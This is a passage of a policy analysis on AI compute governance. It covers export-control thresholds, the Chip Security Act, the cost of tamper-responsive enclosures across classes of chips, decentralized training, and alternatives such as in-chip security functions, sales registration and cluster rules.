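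Manufacturers adapt their chips to whatever a rule measures, and if a rule covers only chips that meet two conditions, a chip can escape by failing either one. The original 2022 export-control test applied only to chips with both high performance and fast links to other chips, and Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links. A year later, BIS replaced the test with simpler thresholds that ignore link speed (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, Federal Register, 2023).

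The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) avoids this weakness by limiting both TPP and memory bandwidth. Officials consider exports to China case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and otherwise presume denial. The H200 qualifies, while the GB300 has about three times the permitted TPP. An independent American laboratory must confirm the specifications before export, and it may test a sample from each batch. The exporter must also explain any change in the specifications since launch. An enclosure mandate would need similar checks, since a manufacturer could otherwise use software to slow a chip below the threshold, then let the buyer restore its full speed.

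A fixed threshold also covers cheaper products over time. A TPP of 4,800 is 30% of an H100's. The GB300 costs $11,000 for performance equal to one H100, so at that rate a chip at the threshold would cost $3,300, and a $200 enclosure would add 6%. If the price of performance halves, the same threshold will cover a $1,650 product, and the enclosure will add 12%. Raising the threshold regularly would prevent this, but it would also exempt chips that regulators considered powerful enough to control a few years earlier.

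### Thresholds for clusters and buyers

In November 2026, the United States adopted a test that combines use, cluster size and buyer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that covered chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a cluster between buildings. TechCrunch calculated that the threshold equals about 750 H100s, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is about 190 GB300s, or fewer than three racks of 72, and the chips alone would cost roughly $8 million.

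The rule counts only chips that already fall into a controlled class, so about 14,000 RTX 5050s would not trigger the requirement, even though they would also add up to 12 million TPP. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. A licensing officer can easily write down this exemption, but an enclosure would have to monitor what the chips compute to distinguish a recommender system from other AI work.

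Chips can become subject to the rule after installation. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a foreign data centre needs permission if it later starts using chips it already has to provide the restricted access. An operator can apply for permission without touching the hardware. If the law required an enclosure instead, the operator might have to shut down the servers while technicians fitted seals, and an inspector would have to confirm that nobody had already altered the chips.

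Some treaty proposals set the limit much lower. A draft international agreement that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Five GB300s or 39 RTX 5090s would exceed that limit, as would about 640 Jetson modules if the treaty counted them as AI chips.

A lower limit makes inspections much more expensive per chip. Under the earlier inspection assumptions, quarterly checks on a cluster of 190 GB300s would cost about $2,000 per accelerator over three years, or nearly 5% of its price. At a separate site with five GB300s, they would cost $38,400 per accelerator, about 90% of its price. MIRI's draft would have countries move their covered clusters into monitored facilities, which would avoid most of these visits.

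A mandate can also reduce the number of inspections by exempting some buyers. The November rule requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying companies with headquarters in the United States. A treaty between rivals could hardly adopt such an exemption, because each side would want to inspect the companies the other trusts most.

### What the Chip Security Act covers

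The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require exporters to secure advanced chips with a way to check whether anyone has diverted them to a prohibited destination. The bill concerns location and would not require enclosures, but lawmakers still had to decide which hardware a security requirement should cover, and they used the export classes.

The original text of the *Chip Security Act* (2025), from Rep. Huizenga's office, covers chips in classes 3A090 and 3A001.z, computers in classes 4A090 and 4A003.z, and products in any similar class that replaces them. The ".z" classes are for products that belong to another category but contain controlled chips or match their performance. Because the bill uses BIS's existing classes, Congress doesn't have to write technical definitions, and the bill's scope changes automatically when BIS revises its thresholds.

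Copying the bill's definition word for word into an enclosure mandate would have some odd results. Class 3A090 includes high-bandwidth memory sold separately, which the November rule expressly leaves out, so the mandate could require an enclosure around memory that a manufacturer has yet to attach to a processor. It would also cover the RTX 5090 and probably the $1,399 Tenstorrent card. The bill applies to chips that companies export or move within foreign countries, so a company that bought its chips in the United States and kept them there would have no obligation. A mandate meant to verify how American companies train their models would need a broader rule.

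The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. Press accounts disagree about what it requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, relaying a congressional press release, says it mandates location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says it does not force companies to install location tracking. These accounts can both be right, because a company could verify a chip's location by sending an auditor to look at it. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), lists periodic audits at the customer's site as one acceptable mechanism. The Commerce Department would choose among the mechanisms.

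The bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, also drafted a version of it as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). By 1 December, lawmakers were circulating revised language from this and three other chip bills for the final defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Congress was still considering the measures on 3 December. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, estimated up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of them would pass (Marketplace (2026), in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*).

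Industry resisted even this narrower requirement. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking provisions "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", although Democratic congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could implement them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). An enclosure would change the hardware far more than a location signal, so manufacturers would probably resist it harder, even on flagship chips, where it adds only a few per cent to the price.

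### How much computing power each cut-off would cover

A coverage curve shows how much of the world's AI computing power a mandate would cover as its threshold falls. Nobody appears to have published one for all five hardware classes. Epoch AI estimates sales of the main data-centre accelerators, but not how many graphics cards and edge modules people use for AI, and data on who owns the hardware are even scarcer.

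The following curve is therefore illustrative and covers one year of sales. Only the flagship sales figure has a firm basis, because it extends the earlier estimate of quarterly GB300 sales to a full year. The other sales figures and all the owner counts are assumptions. The number of designs follows from the production runs assumed earlier. The last column uses the earlier dollar costs of tamper-responsive enclosures and leaves out lost repairs and slower computing.

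| Hardware added, from most to least powerful | Units | Performance, in H100s | Cumulative share | Designs | Owners | Cost of enclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 class | 3 million | 11.7 million | 84% | 3 | 300 | $1.5 billion |
| Many-chip boards | 10,000 | 29,000 | 84% | 2 | 100 | $15 million |
| RTX 5090 class | 1 million | 420,000 | 87% | 20 | 500,000 | $295 million |
| Inference cards | 500,000 | 60,000 | 88% | 10 | 1,000 | $96 million |
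| RTX 5050 class | 30 million | 1.6 million | 99% | 600 | 25 million | $6.9 billion |
| Jetson class | 5 million | 125,000 | 100% | 10 | 50,000 | $745 million |

Enclosing only the flagships would cover 84% of the performance for 16% of the cost of enclosing everything. Each percentage point of coverage costs about $18 million with flagships, $98 million with RTX 5090s and $600 million with RTX 5050s. Adding the RTX 5090 class raises coverage by three percentage points but increases the number of owners from about 400 to half a million.

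A price cut-off would add hardware in a slightly different order. Lowering it to $999 would add five million Jetson modules, which provide less than 1% of the performance, but not yet the RTX 5050s, which provide 11%.

The result depends most on what counts as AI computing power. If the average low-end graphics card were twice as powerful as an RTX 5050, the flagship share would fall to 75%. If only 5% of those cards ever ran AI models, the share would rise to 94%. For frontier training, which needs fast links between chips, the relevant share would probably be higher still. The table leaves out Chinese accelerators and Google's chips, the latter of which would raise the flagship share. It also leaves out phones and laptops, which would lower the share if the regulator counted their theoretical performance.

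A mandate on new sales would take time to cover all the chips in use. If accelerators stay in service for four years and the same amount of computing power is sold each year, a mandate on all new flagships covers 25% of flagship computing power after one year and 50% after two. If that amount doubles every year, the mandate covers 53% after one year and 80% after two, because recent chips make up most of the total. Rapid growth therefore makes retrofitting old hardware less important, if the regulator cares about the share of computing power and not a fixed amount.

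### A precedent from digital television

American regulators have already had to decide how far down a product range to require an expensive component. In August 2002, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered manufacturers to put digital tuners in new televisions, starting with the largest screens. In 2005, it brought forward the deadlines for smaller sets.

| Screen size | Dates set in 2002 | Final date for all sets |
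|---|---|---|
| 36 inches and above | Half of sets by July 2004, all by July 2005 | July 2005 |
| 25 to 35 inches | Half by July 2005, all by July 2006 | March 2006 |
| 13 to 24 inches | All by July 2007 | March 2007 |
| Under 13 inches | None | March 2007 |

The parties' cost estimates differed by a factor of more than ten. The manufacturers' trade group, the Consumer Electronics Association, estimated that a tuner would add about $200 to the price of a set. The consultancy Arthur D. Little, in a study that broadcasters submitted, predicted that the cost would fall to $16 by 2006 if every new set had a tuner. For example, adding $200 would raise the price of a large $2,000 television by 10% and double the price of a small $200 one. Adding $16 would raise the price of the small television by only 8%.

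The FCC's schedule relied on this difference. Large sets could absorb the early cost of tuners, and their prices were falling anyway. Producing tuners in volume for large sets would let manufacturers reduce the cost before the requirement applied to small ones. The FCC also argued that the market would not solve the problem by itself, because broadcasters had little reason to offer digital programmes that few people could receive, and few viewers would pay for tuners while there was little to watch.

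The trade group challenged the order in court, arguing that the FCC lacked the authority to issue it and that most households, which had cable or satellite, would pay for a tuner they didn't need. In October 2003, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the order in *Consumer Electronics Association v. FCC*. The court held that a 1962 law, written to make manufacturers include tuners for ultra-high-frequency channels, let the FCC require sets to receive all the frequencies it assigned to television. It also found the FCC's treatment of the costs reasonable.

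Requiring tuners in only half of television sets worked less well. In 2005, manufacturers and retailers complained that shops preferred to order the sets without tuners because they were cheaper. They asked the FCC to drop the 50% requirement for medium-sized sets, but the FCC kept it and moved up the date by which all of those sets needed tuners. Requiring enclosures on half of a manufacturer's accelerators would create the same incentive to buy the cheaper version, and the buyers most eager to avoid monitoring would choose the chips without enclosures.

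The comparison supports phasing in a mandate from expensive products to cheap ones, but gives less support for extending it to the cheapest. A tuner is mostly electronics, so integration and volume can greatly reduce its cost, whereas much of an enclosure's cost comes from assembly, batteries and shipping. Even if mass production cut the cost of parts and assembly by 92%, as predicted for tuners, the enclosure's total cost share would still be about 6% for the Jetson Orin Nano and 9% for the RTX 5050.

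The FCC's mandate also had a different purpose, which was to give each household a way to receive digital television, and a small set did that as well as a large one. Covering only large screens would have left many viewers without a signal, but a regulator of AI computing power can leave out a million small chips and lose very little coverage. Television owners also had no reason to break their tuners, so the FCC didn't need to inspect homes.

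### Cost, risk and the number of owners

A regulator could require an enclosure only where it adds less than, say, 5% to the price. This would protect buyers of cheap hardware from a large price rise, and manufacturers would find it easier to accept. But because the cost share doesn't measure what a chip can do, a 5% limit would exempt the $1,399 Tenstorrent card, even though its performance is above the export threshold. It would also favour low-margin hardware, as the comparison of Google's TPU with the H100 showed.

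Starting with risk avoids spending money on hardware that poses little of it. The regulator would first decide what it wants to prevent, then identify the chips that make it possible. If the aim is to verify limits on frontier training, the list would consist mainly of flagship chips in large, tightly connected clusters. The list could extend to single graphics cards if the regulator wants to control who can run a dangerous model that has already been trained. But risk is harder to measure than price, and better software can make a chip more useful without changing its total processing performance (TPP).

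Neither of these tests includes the number of owners, which also limits what a mandate can cover in practice. Inspecting a few hundred operators is comparable to existing work on nuclear facilities, whereas inspecting half a million owners would involve many private homes. The number of manufacturers matters too. A shared enclosure design can reduce the cost of having many models, but it doesn't make cards in homes easier to inspect.

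A regulator should start with risk, because cost and the number of owners don't show whether a chip is worth covering. For the chips that are, the regulator should generally use the number of owners to decide how far the mandate extends, and the enclosure's share of the chip's price to decide how strong an enclosure to require. For example, a tamper-responsive enclosure for the RTX 5090 may be affordable at 7% of the card's price, but requiring one on every card would affect hundreds of thousands of gamers for a small gain in coverage. A mandate that applied only to clusters above a certain size could exempt them and still cover a company with 2,000 of the cards in one building. If the purpose is to verify past use, that company could use seals, which cost about 2% of the card's price.

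Cost would become the main obstacle if many small, scattered chips could do the work that a mandate is meant to control. The flagships' share of computing power would then greatly overstate the mandate's effect, and the regulator would have to either require tens of millions of enclosures or leave a large gap in coverage. Slow connections between scattered chips make this unlikely for frontier training at present. The case for covering only flagships is weaker for running finished models, because a small model may need only one card.

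## Handling hardware too cheap to enclose

If a mandate covers only flagship accelerators, manufacturers will still sell tens of millions of graphics cards and edge modules a year without an enclosure. Whether this matters depends on how well those chips can replace flagships.

### What cheap chips lack

The table shows how many chips it would take to match the peak performance of 100,000 H100s, roughly the scale O'Gara and colleagues give for frontier training. The last column shows how many would be needed to hold a 1-terabyte model, which is about the size of the largest models with published weights (the numbers that make up a model), according to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*.

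| Product | Memory per chip | Chips to match 100,000 H100s | Power for those chips | Chips to hold a 1 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 288 GB | 26,000 | 36 MW | 4 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 238,000 | 137 MW | 32 |
| RTX 5050 | 8 GB | 1.9 million | 245 MW | 125 |
| Jetson Orin NX | 16 GB | 4 million | 100 MW | 63 |

Memory is the first obstacle. A chip that can't hold the whole model must store part of it and exchange intermediate results with the chips that store the rest. Training needs several times as much memory as the weights alone, so it requires even more chips.

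Those exchanges depend on the links between chips. Nvidia's B200s exchange data at 1.8 terabytes per second, more than 100,000 times the speed of a typical home upload connection. Cards in the same room can use cables much faster than a home connection, but they still lack the dedicated links of a flagship chip.

Using cheap chips also takes more power and space. The RTX 5090s in the table would use almost four times as much power as the GB300s and, at four cards per computer, would fill about 60,000 computers. If 3% of the cards failed each year, technicians would have to replace about 20 a day.

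The software is also harder to write, particularly if the chips have many owners. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) points out that institutions with spare GPUs keep them behind firewalls and run incompatible software, and that no single operator controls them all. A company that bought its own cards would avoid these problems, but not the failures or the slow links.

### Training over slow connections

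In ordinary training, each chip processes some text, calculates how the weights should change and shares the result with the other chips before the next step. They do this several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates what would happen if developers trained DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters (another word for weights), in the same way over home connections of 60 megabits per second. A single exchange would take

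2 × 671 billion × 32 bits / 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

and training takes about 235,000 exchanges, so the whole run would last 5,000 years.

Researchers have greatly reduced this problem by making the chips communicate less. In a method called DiLoCo, each participant trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the participants combine their changes. Its developers found that participants could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Participants can also compress what they send.

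| Training run | Parameters | Hardware | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 112 H100s in 14 groups | 82.1% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants, each with at least eight B200s | 94.5% |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds exchanging results. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. The paper cautions that the two models also differ in their data and training methods. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and is far behind current frontier models.

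The share of time spent computing also overstates efficiency, because it doesn't measure how much the model learns from each operation. Epoch AI cites experiments in which training with eight participants instead of one took 1.5 times as much computation for the same result. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 participants would need

1.5^(log 10,000 / log 8) ≈ 6

times as much computation as a single data centre. Epoch AI describes this as a naive extrapolation, since nobody has tested the method at that scale.

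Neither run in the table used cheap hardware. A server with eight B200s costs about $335,000, so 20 servers would have cost nearly $7 million. A mandate that applied only to large clusters might miss these flagship GPUs. That is a good reason to require an enclosure on every flagship chip, whatever the size of its cluster.

The evidence for training on cheap chips comes from smaller models. The company Pluralis trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters on a volunteer network by dividing the model among the participants, so none of them needed enough memory to hold all of it. Larger models suit this approach better than small ones. If a developer doubles the width of each layer, the traffic between participants doubles but the computation quadruples, so the chips spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues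 that networks of small actors could train capable models if developers could divide training into parts that fit consumer hardware.

The gap in scale remains very large. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, in the training text. Covenant-72B, with 1.1 trillion tokens, therefore used

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet-based training runs used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of what the largest models then required. The scale of these runs has been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet-based training would catch up in about five and a half years.

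Epoch AI doubts that decentralized training will catch up with frontier training this decade, because the networks would have to attract an enormous amount of hardware. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have completed a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough for the previous generation of frontier models. But Folding@home recruited its volunteers openly, which a project trying to evade a mandate could not do.

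### Running finished models

Inference is much easier to split across cards than training. One user's request doesn't depend on another's, so 1,000 cards can serve 1,000 users without exchanging any data, provided the model fits on each card. Several devices can also share a larger model. EXO Labs, which develops software for this, says a cluster of consumer devices can run DeepSeek-V3. This shows it is possible, but not that the cluster could compete with flagship chips on speed or cost.

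Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. If someone trained a model dangerous enough to require control, a regulator would have to monitor even small clusters. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because nobody could prove to a rival country that every copy was gone. Barnett therefore argues for preventing the training of such models, which he considers much easier than containing them afterwards.

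Some training now consists largely of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. More than 800 machines generated attempts for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, and did about four times as much computation as the machines that adjusted the weights. Exempt chips could therefore do a substantial part of this kind of training, even if they remain poor at the rest.

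### When exempt chips become attractive

An owner has a reason to switch to exempt hardware if the burden of the enclosure exceeds the extra cost of doing the same work on exempt chips. This can be written as

e + b > r − 1

where r is the cost of the work on exempt chips divided by its cost on covered chips without enclosures. The enclosure's cost, e, and the amount the owner would pay to avoid the inconvenience, b, are both fractions of the covered chips' cost.

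The example below is a company running a model small enough to fit on a single graphics card. It compares the three-year cost of hardware and electricity for the peak performance of one H100. The GB300 figure uses the per-GPU price of a full rack, $56,000. The graphics cards sit four to a computer, at an assumed $2,000 per computer, and electricity costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour.

| Cost per H100 of performance | GB300 | RTX 5090 | RTX 5050 |
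|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $14,400, including servers | $11,900 | $7,900 |
| Host computers | – | $1,200 | $9,400 |
| Electricity | $900 | $3,600 | $6,400 |
| **Total** | **$15,300** | **$16,700** | **$23,700** |
| **Extra cost (r − 1)** | – | **9%** | **55%** |

In the central case, a tamper-responsive enclosure and its related losses cost $1,206 per GB300, or about $310 per H100 of performance. This makes e about 2%, well below the 9% extra cost of using RTX 5090s. In the high case, e is about 8%, so a modest inconvenience would be enough to make the company switch to RTX 5090s. Although the RTX 5050 is the cheapest of the three per unit of performance, it would not be attractive in either case because it needs so many computers and so much electricity.

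These results depend heavily on the price of graphics cards. If the RTX 5090 cost $2,500 instead of $5,000, the work would cost 30% less on those cards than on GB300s, and the company would have reason to choose them even without a mandate. If a model were too large for one card and slow links between cards halved their useful output, the extra cost of using $5,000 cards instead of GB300s would rise from 9% to 118%.

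Enclosures cost too little to push frontier training onto unenclosed hardware. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, models training over ordinary internet connections and finds that it costs about three times as much as training in a single cluster. That extra 200% is far more than the 2–8% that the owner would save by avoiding an enclosure. Rahman recommends chip registries and limits on memory as safeguards.

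Inspections could lead small owners to switch to exempt chips even when the enclosure alone would not. Quarterly checks at a separate site with five GB300s would cost $38,400 per accelerator under the earlier assumptions, or about 64% of the cost of the work. If the owner had to pay for these checks, even using RTX 5050s would be cheaper. A regulator could prevent this by inspecting small sites less often or by paying for the inspections.

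The test works for owners who only want to save money. Someone planning a forbidden training run may pay triple the cost because the run could not go ahead on covered chips. In that case b in the formula is very large, and the regulator has to rely on detecting the project.

### Security functions inside the chip

A chip can contain its own security functions, which cost much less than an enclosure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design that spreads 10,000 small blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Each block reduces a usage allowance as the chip computes and stops essential circuits when the allowance runs out. Together, the blocks would have at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

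On a small chip that costs an assumed $50 to make, 1% more silicon would add about 50 cents. Design and testing would add another $2 per chip if they cost $20 million and the maker sold 10 million chips. Every board built around the chip would share the design and testing cost, so a maker of cameras or graphics cards would not have to design and certify anything for each product. This avoids the main fixed-cost problem of enclosures on cheap hardware.

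The H100 already counts its operations and measures its power use and memory traffic, and a regulator could ask for those records at almost no hardware cost. But Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined owner, because engineers designed the counters to find faults and made them accessible through the firmware.

Many chips also offer a trusted execution environment, a protected area that keeps programs and data private from the machine's operator. The chip records which software starts there and signs the record with a built-in key, so a remote inspector can check that a particular program started on genuine hardware. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) notes that Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use this technology for private AI services. A regulator could therefore build on functions that companies have commercial reasons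 to develop.

However, a signed report covers only the program it describes. The operator might run a second program on the same machine and report only the first. Gloria Z calculates that an operator who hid 1% of the computing power of a 10,000-GPU data centre could use it to carry out 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 100 days. Inspectors would need to account for all of the chip's activity, for instance by comparing the reports with electricity use.

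Physical access is a more basic weakness. Researchers have published software and physical methods that expose protected data or keys. The manufacturer can fix some flaws with an update, but Gloria Z considers physical key extraction comparatively easy for a state. The inspector also has to trust the manufacturer, because anyone who controls its signing keys could certify false reports.

### A separate security chip

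A separate chip could add similar functions without changing the accelerator. No price appears to exist for a chip designed to monitor AI hardware, but the trusted platform module priced earlier costs less than $1. With an assumed $2 for soldering, testing and setting up its keys, the total would be under $3 per board.

Such a chip could identify the board, store keys securely and confirm that the board had started with approved firmware. Gloria Z points to OpenTitan and Caliptra, whose published security-chip designs are easier for countries that distrust each other to check. The security chip could not detect what the accelerator beside it was computing unless the data also passed through the security chip. An owner with physical access could bypass it, disconnect it or move it to another board. Petrie and Aarne warn that retrofitted hardware may be easier to separate from the accelerator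 than circuits inside the main chip.

### Registration of sales

Registration requires no hardware. At the $1 per unit per year assumed for inspections, it would cost $3 per unit over three years, and a regulator could spend less by registering only bulk purchases. The records would show who first bought the chips and which buyers were collecting large numbers of them, but not what owners did with the chips or where the chips went after an unreported resale.

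Registration is particularly useful against scattered training because that method needs more hardware than training in a single data centre. It also works better for new chips than for old ones. Barnett considers it much easier to track production, which happens in a few factories, than to find chips already sold. Every year of unregistered sales therefore adds to the number of chips that would be hard to find under a later rule.

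### Rules that apply to clusters

A cluster rule, such as the limit of 16 H100s in MIRI's draft treaty, applies only when someone connects many chips. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a second limit of 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s, and estimates that this would nearly double the cost of secret training and require five times as many sites.

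| Product | Chips needed to exceed the computing limit | Chips needed to exceed the memory limit |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 5 | 5 |
| RTX 5090 | 39 | 41 |
| RTX 5050 | 302 | 161 |
| Jetson Orin NX | 641 | 81 |

The new memory limit makes little difference for the GB300 or the RTX 5090, but it covers far smaller clusters of Jetson modules, which have a lot of memory for their speed. The treaty text refers to accelerator memory, while MIRI's summary of the change refers to high-bandwidth memory, a type that graphics cards and Jetson modules don't use. A law that copied the summary would exempt these cheap chips from the memory limit.

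The rule costs nothing for people who own one or two cards. For a company with 2,000 RTX 5090s in one building, quarterly inspections at $16,000 per field day would cost about $290 per card over three years, or 6% of the card's price. At $2,000 per field day, they would cost $36 per card. Inspectors could confirm the number of cards and how the company had connected them, but would need seals or other monitoring to know what happened between visits.

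An undeclared cluster is harder to deal with because a few dozen cards leave little trace in electricity records. The regulator would depend on sales registration, tips from employees and inspections of suspicious sites. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that manufacturers might also want to detect such clusters, because using gaming GPUs for large-scale AI training breaches Nvidia's terms of service and undercuts sales of data-centre products.

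### One enclosure around a tray or room

Once a company has gathered its cards, one boundary can protect many of them. Assuming a cage, door seals and protected cameras cost $50,000 for the room with 2,000 cards, they would add $25 per card, or 0.5% of the price. Enclosing individual trays would cost more, as the earlier comparison of shared enclosures showed, but would keep technicians away from the chips during routine work elsewhere in the room.

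A sealed room could show whether anyone had entered or removed equipment, but not what the chips were computing. To check that, inspectors would also have to monitor the room's network connections or put a guarantee processor inside. Technicians' regular visits would give the owner chances to alter the hardware. Because all 2,000 cards would keep working after the seal was broken, a room could support only claims about past use.

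### Does the gap justify any requirement?

O'Gara and colleagues argue that governance should focus on frontier developers. Only a few companies work at that scale, and regulators can supervise them without burdening start-ups and academic researchers. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules for those chips would barely affect the rest of the electronics industry. Epoch AI's forecast supports this position for frontier training this decade.

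Others expect the gap to grow. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that scattered training would make AI development harder to detect and shut down. Barnett's argument relies more on better algorithms, which reduce the computation needed for a given ability. Published estimates of the reduction range from threefold to 60-fold a year. A model that takes 100,000 H100s to train today could be trained in the same time on 16 after about eight years at the lower rate, or about two years at the higher one. The range is too wide to give a reliable date, but even at the lower rate, a rule that covers only large clusters would eventually fail.

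Much of the detailed case for concern comes from MIRI, which advocates an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. Its researchers set a stricter standard than would a government that only wants to know which companies train the largest models. But the two sides disagree more about the future than about present policy. Barnett also wants to begin with large training runs, because he thinks controlling inference would be much harder.

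A cluster rule and registration of bulk sales are reasonable first steps for hardware without enclosures. Both cost little and don't affect most owners, and a regulator can tighten them if small clusters become more capable. Registering all 36 million graphics cards and edge modules in the illustrative year of sales would cost about $108 million over three years, compared with $7.9 billion for enclosing them.

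Security functions inside cheap chips are harder to postpone. Petrie and Aarne estimate that flagships with new built-in hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier development. Replacing cheap chips could take longer, because people keep using old graphics cards and cameras. If governments wait until a small cluster can run a dangerous model, most of the chips in use will lack the functions. Adding these functions now would cost a few dollars per chip for protection that may never be needed and that a skilled owner could defeat. That expense is easier to justify for the RTX 5090, which already exceeds the main export threshold, than for a chip in a camera.
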